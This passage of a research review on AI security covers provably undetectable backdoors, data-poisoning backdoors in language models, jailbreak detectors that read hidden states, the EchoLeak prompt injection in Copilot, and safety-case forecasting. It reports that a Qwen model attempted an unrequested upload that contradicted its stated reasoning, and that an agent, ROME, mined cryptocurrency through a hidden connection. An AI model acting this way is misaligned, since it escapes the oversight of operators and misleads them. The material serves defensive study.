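Detecting a backdoor can take exponentially long. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, an efficient algorithm can also detect their backdoors. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any efficient computation. This holds even when the backdoor changes the output for a single input, although a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly detect such a backdoor.

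The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs a scrambled version came from. The attacker uses it to hide the instruction that checks for the trigger.

Other classes are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and an exception that affects very few inputs requires a long chain. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input followed an unusually long chain. This takes one run of the tree, which is faster than learning a replacement.

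Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, although a trained network might be hard to interpret for other reasons. They also note that a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger. A developer with complete training records may therefore be in a much better position than the defender in the game.

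In another respect, the game is too easy for the defender, because it picks the trigger at random and real attackers usually choose their own. Christiano and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that the trigger isn't random either in deceptive alignment, the case that motivated them, where an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training.

### Language models

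Cryptography gives much less help to an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning a language model's training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples (the answers paired with them). The model must then learn a rule for recognising triggers during training. If the attacker managed this with 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that no efficient method can learn, because the model couldn't learn it in training either.

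Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93% accuracy.

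Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides then scored between 48% and 51% on new lists, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

A defender's main difficulty is getting the labelled triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model won't have. Kaneko obtained some with an existing method for reconstructing triggers from a backdoored model. The method worked when a trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but usually failed with ten. The theorem also doesn't help a defender find out whether a model has a backdoor.

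Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who can edit the weights directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier method that builds cryptography into a language model so that nobody can efficiently find a trigger, even with the weights. The method does not fully hide the backdoor's presence, however. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) constructs white-box undetectable backdoors for networks that developers obfuscate after training, and outlines similar backdoors for language models. This works only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the technique far from practical.

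Black-box safety tests have limits even without an attacker. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave differently in a rare, hidden context. If the context occurs in one input in 10,000, testers who try 10,000 random inputs have a 37% chance of never seeing it. The paper proves that in such cases neither fixed nor adaptive black-box tests can reduce their error below a certain level. It also shows that probing a model's internal activity can overcome this limit if that activity reveals the context.

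*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a similar limit for filters that are separate from the language model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally infeasible for such a filter to reliably block harmful prompts or outputs. Like the other proofs, this one shows that such cases exist, but not how often they will occur.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

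A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it gets a random 15% of questions wrong, possibly including 7 + 5. To find 7 + 5 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program calculate 7 + 40 = 47, then 5 − 40 = 65 (−35 wraps around to 65), and finally 47 + 65 = 12. Each attempt takes three calculations, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts, each with a new random number, is almost always right.

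The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers are regular enough. When they are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line with the suspicious input, extrapolate to that input, repeat this many times, and take the median. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for the suspicious input, but cannot have corrupted its answers to most random queries without making the model visibly inaccurate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

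The defender needs only to query the model. Ordinary randomized smoothing also works through queries, but it fails here because it uses only points near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt all of them. The noise-based defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 works only if the defender knows roughly how much the backdoor changes an input.

To remove a backdoor with the basic linear method when there are 100 input values, the defender needs a model whose error on most inputs is about 2,000 times smaller than the error they are willing to accept. The defender also needs to know how inputs are distributed and, above all, that the correct answers follow the required pattern. That last assumption might be reasonable for a simple scoring formula, but nobody has shown that it holds for recognising birds in photographs or answering questions in a chat.

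### Assumptions and scope

In the table, "access" means what the defender can see.

| Result | Main assumption | Access | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor in any classifier | One-way functions exist | Queries only | Efficiently finding any input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Backdoor in the random weights of a network with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Weights and training data | Any efficient test for the backdoor |
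| Backdoor in a deep network with a fixed random first layer | The network meets three design constraints | Weights | Reliable detection, even with unlimited computing power |
| Detection implies classification | Distances obey the triangle inequality | Any | A detector robust up to e when no classifier, however slow, is robust up to e/2 |
| Defence game, unlimited computing | ε is not small compared with 1/VC dimension | Full description and one suspicious input | Reliable detection by any method |
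| Defence game, circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Full description and one suspicious input | Efficient detection, even of a backdoor that changes one answer |
| Reconstruction of poisoned backdoors | The backdoor enters only through labels, and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker | Weights | A backdoor that the attacker can install but the defender cannot efficiently reconstruct |
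| Removal without detection | Correct answers follow a known type of regular pattern | Queries, and in some versions labelled data | A backdoor that still controls the corrected answers |

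## Evidence from systems in use

Once a model is in use, its operator can record what people send it and how it responds. The operator can use these records to detect an attack in progress and, in principle, to measure how often real attacks succeed, which is what a forecast of susceptibility is meant to predict.

### How live detectors work

The most common live detectors are classifiers that check a model's input or output. An input classifier estimates the probability that a prompt, web page or email contains an attack, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. If a pupil asks the homework tutor for a scene in which a character reads an essay aloud, the input classifier may detect only a request for fiction, but the output classifier can detect the essay. The output classifier has to run while the tutor is still writing, or the pupil will have the essay before the classifier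 flags it. With an agent, the important output is the action, so an operator can check each email or file transfer before allowing it.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) reviews several other ways to detect attacks from text. Rule-based filters look for known attack patterns. Perplexity filters flag prompts whose tokens are hard to predict, which works well against attacks that add gibberish, but they can also flag many harmless prompts. Some detectors use only the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer.

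A detector can also read the model's hidden states, as Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents did. This adds little computation because the model computes those states anyway, but only someone who runs the model can do it.

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless users. An alarm means only that a prompt looks like an attack. The model might have refused the prompt anyway.

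### Two studies of internal signals

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the hidden states of eight open models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they arranged the hidden states in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and internal values, then used tensor decomposition to summarise the table as 20 recurring patterns. They trained small classifiers to identify jailbreaks from how strongly each prompt showed each pattern. The classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

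Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifiers to interrupt jailbreaks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. For each prompt, the system skipped any layer whose activity indicated a jailbreak with a probability above 0.7. The table gives the results for 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts.

| Part skipped | Jailbreaks stopped | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts answered normally | Harmless prompts disrupted |
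|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the whole layer | 78 | 22 | 94 | 6 |
| Attention only | 61 | 39 | 92 | 8 |

A jailbreak counted as stopped if the answer was not harmful, even if it was incoherent. Kadali and Papalexakis don't give a success rate for the same prompts without the intervention, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

As with backdoor scanners, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones if attacks were rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the better version would disrupt about 77 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it stopped.

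The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, and most used familiar tricks such as role play, so this was not a test on unseen kinds of attack. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test attacks that a program optimises against a model, which they left for future work. Most of the 22 missed prompts repeatedly told the model to stay in a persona. Attacks can also stay below the threshold if their influence is spread thinly over many layers.

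Nikolenko and colleagues studied entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. A language model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so researchers can calculate the entropy at every token of a prompt and at any layer.

They compared the average entropy of a prompt with the trend in its entropy, measured by Kendall's τ. Suppose the entropy at five successive tokens is 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. It falls from the earlier token to the later one in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The same values in reverse order have the same average, 3.7, but a τ of +0.8.

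The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, with three collections of harmful requests and three of harmless prompts. The trend in entropy along a prompt separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the average entropy did. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the last one. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen but rise on Gemma, so an operator would have to calibrate the method for each model.

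Nikolenko and colleagues scored the signal by its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the study gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. They present the result as a diagnosis of where the signal lies, not as a finished detector. They did not check whether any of the prompts produced a harmful answer, so the signal may partly reflect how people word harmful requests. Consistent with this, it was weaker when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style.

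This score was trained without any attacks, so testing it on three collections is a partial test of how well it generalises. But the collections differ more in their harmful requests than in how they disguise them, and the comparison doesn't test how the score would respond to an unfamiliar jailbreaking method. An attacker who knew how the score worked might also learn to evade it, as researchers did with ten image detectors in 2017.

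### A prompt injection against a deployed assistant

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the user later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the assistant could send private information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch such instructions. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it had not affected any customers.

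In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already shown that hidden text on a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat. They warned of this kind of attack but did not predict a success rate for Copilot that EchoLeak could confirm or refute. EchoLeak exploited both the model's susceptibility and flaws in the surrounding software, and a test of the model alone would have missed those flaws.

Newer agents have more of this surrounding software. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes self-hosted agents that keep information over long periods, take in outside material and use tools. An injected instruction might therefore stay in an agent's memory and take effect days later, when it is harder to connect the result with the logs of the original web page or email.

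### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported what looked like a compromised model. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The model's weights are public, and *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more than three million downloads.

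*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test. The task, from a Microsoft security benchmark, was to write a rule that detects a malicious download followed by execution of the downloaded script. The model instead inspected temporary files, the available tools and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a fixed test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The command included none of the information the model had gathered, and Cohere's closed test environment blocked the connection.

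There was reason to suspect a backdoor because nobody had asked for an upload, the address belonged to the cloud service of the model's maker, and the action contradicted the stated reasoning. The behaviour also occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, as one would expect from a backdoor with an unusual trigger. But when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule. A reliable trigger in the prompt would have worked both times, so the rerun is evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor, though it doesn't rule out one that acts only occasionally.

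The model's behavior may also have an innocent explanation. Cohere acknowledged that the model might have learned to make such requests from its training environments. Some security specialists suggested that the model was creating activity to test its rule, but Franzen points out that the rule was supposed to detect a download, not an upload. The storage address did not exist when VentureBeat checked it, but it might have existed during the test.

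A similar case earlier in 2026, in which behaviour resembling a break-in arose without an attacker, makes a training quirk a more plausible explanation. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent called ROME, which set off security alarms while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it. Without instructions from the researchers, it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

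Cohere investigated further by giving Qwen the start of its own recorded work and part of a command, then letting it continue. Cornelißen reports that in 23% to 36% of these continuations, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers can obtain login credentials. The text supplied in such tests can strongly influence what the model does. At one step, changing the text raised the share of continuations containing a web address from 4% to 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere said that the original attempt had happened without such prompting.

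Cohere also had a commercial interest in the result, because it competes with Alibaba and sells models to governments. It published no comparable tests of other models, so its report doesn't show that Qwen behaves unusually.

### What the 64 replays found

The security company Check Point, which sells protection for AI agents, replayed the incident 64 times and described the experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Each replay gave the model the recorded command up to just before the destination, and the model had to complete the address (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026).

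The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local. Since each host appeared at least once, none can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays. This is strong evidence that the model does not reliably produce one fixed destination in this context. A backdoor could still vary its destinations or depend on a trigger that was not in the replayed text.

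In another experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier and changed the order in which a command checked for two transfer tools. The order affected how often the model then used one of them to contact the network. Whether the model attempts this therefore seems to depend partly on incidental details of the preceding text.

The replays can't show how often the model would attempt an upload on its own. The chance of an upload is the chance that the model starts such a command multiplied by the chance that it completes the command with an outside address. Replaying from the middle of the command measures only the second factor. To measure both, testers would have to run the task from the beginning. If the rate on this task were one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 fresh runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

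Wes separates four claims that people had treated as one: that the model started an upload, that it chose a particular destination, that data reached that destination, and that somebody intended this. Cohere's recording supports the first claim, and the replays make a fixed destination less likely. Nobody has shown that any data arrived. The replays also can't reveal intent, because a training accident and a deliberate backdoor could produce the same text. Alibaba's training records or a search for a trigger might help settle that question.

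Operators can act before settling this question. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company whose agents take ten million steps a week could see up to 100 such attempts a week. Cornelißen recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and logging every tool call, including blocked ones, since Cohere noticed the attempt only because it could see a blocked call. A monitor that relied on the model's stated reasoning would have missed the attempt, and Cohere says a reasoning trace is not a security boundary.

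### From attacker effort to a release decision

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know how people will attack it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), shows how a hypothetical developer could use test results in that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The developer has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to get past them. A simulation then combines this estimate with assumptions about how long attackers will keep trying and how much harm they could do if they succeed.

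All the numbers in this small example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. Of these, 700 will give up after two hours, 280 after 20 hours and 20 after 200 hours. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour and finding one takes m hours on average, the chance of finding one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m). The table compares an average of 50 hours with an average of five, which might apply after somebody publishes a useful trick.

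| Hours before giving up | People | Jailbreaks if the average search takes 50 hours | If it takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 27 | 231 |
| 20 | 280 | 92 | 275 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 139 | 526 |

Suppose also that each jailbreak adds a one in 10,000 chance of an event that causes $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1,000 per jailbreak. The total expected harm is about $139,000 a year if the average search takes 50 hours and $526,000 if it takes five. Without safeguards, all 1,000 people would succeed and the expected harm would be $1 million. A developer whose limit is $200,000 a year could release the model only if the average search time stayed above about 30 hours.

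A full simulation would generate many imaginary attackers with different skills and budgets and show how uncertain the total is, but the example still shows which inputs matter. Nearly all of the 20 most persistent people succeed in both cases, so the safeguards make almost no difference to them. If those people were also the most capable of causing harm, counting every jailbreak as equally harmful would make the safeguards look far more useful than they are.

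Developers can measure the search time at least roughly, as AISI did with its experts, although they then have to convert expert hours into hours for a typical attacker. Estimates of the number of attackers and the harm per success depend much more on judgement. A precise total can hide this difference, so a developer should check whether the decision changes when these inputs vary by a factor of ten. In the example, the release would fail if there were 10,000 attackers instead of 1,000.

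Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps updating its risk estimate after release. If testers or outsiders find faster ways past the safeguards, the predicted risk rises, and the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access before anyone observes harm.

### Comparing forecasts with attacks after release

Waiting for harm would be a poor way to check such a forecast. In the example, the chance of a year without a harmful event is about 99% if the average search takes 50 hours and 95% if it takes five, so a year without one would barely help the developer tell which search time is right. The number of jailbreaks would be much more informative if the developer could count them, since there would be 139 with the 50-hour search and 526 with the five-hour search.

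Most of the evidence for forecasting methods comes from the laboratory. Jones and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Helm and colleagues checked their predictions against further test attacks, not against attacks on a released product. To test a forecast in the field, a developer would have to record an expected success rate for a stated kind of attacker before release, then log real attempts of that kind and judge them by the same standard. Even then, a mismatch could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the attackers differed from those in the threat model.

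Live detectors can supply these counts only if their error rates are known precisely. Suppose a detector catches 78% of jailbreaks and flags 6% of harmless prompts, the rates in Kadali and Papalexakis's better result. If a share q of prompts are jailbreaks, the detector will flag a share 0.78q + 0.06(1 − q) of prompts. An operator who finds that it flags 6.5% of prompts would calculate that 0.7% are jailbreaks. But if the true false-alarm rate were 6.5%, the same result would be consistent with no jailbreaks. A test on 100 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish these two cases, because six false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

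Public incident reports are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Victims may never notice a successful attack, and companies that do notice may keep it private. Twenty public incidents in a year could mean 40 successful attacks if operators notice half and report all of those, or 400 if they notice a tenth and report half of those. Some reports may also describe accidents that only look like attacks, as the Qwen and ROME cases might.

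Reports also usually leave out the number of attempts. Twenty successes in 1,000 attempts would indicate a very susceptible system, while 20 in 10 million would indicate a fairly resistant one. Popular products will tend to have more incidents because more people attack them. Sometimes the product is also unknown. Bot Mutiny relays a statement from India's cybersecurity agency that AI agents had reached live systems during testing and read personal data, but the agency did not name the providers or the organisations affected.

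Cohere's figure for Qwen is more informative than most incident reports because it is a rate, measured over the calls in Cohere's own evaluation runs. A company that uses the model for other tasks could see a higher or lower rate.
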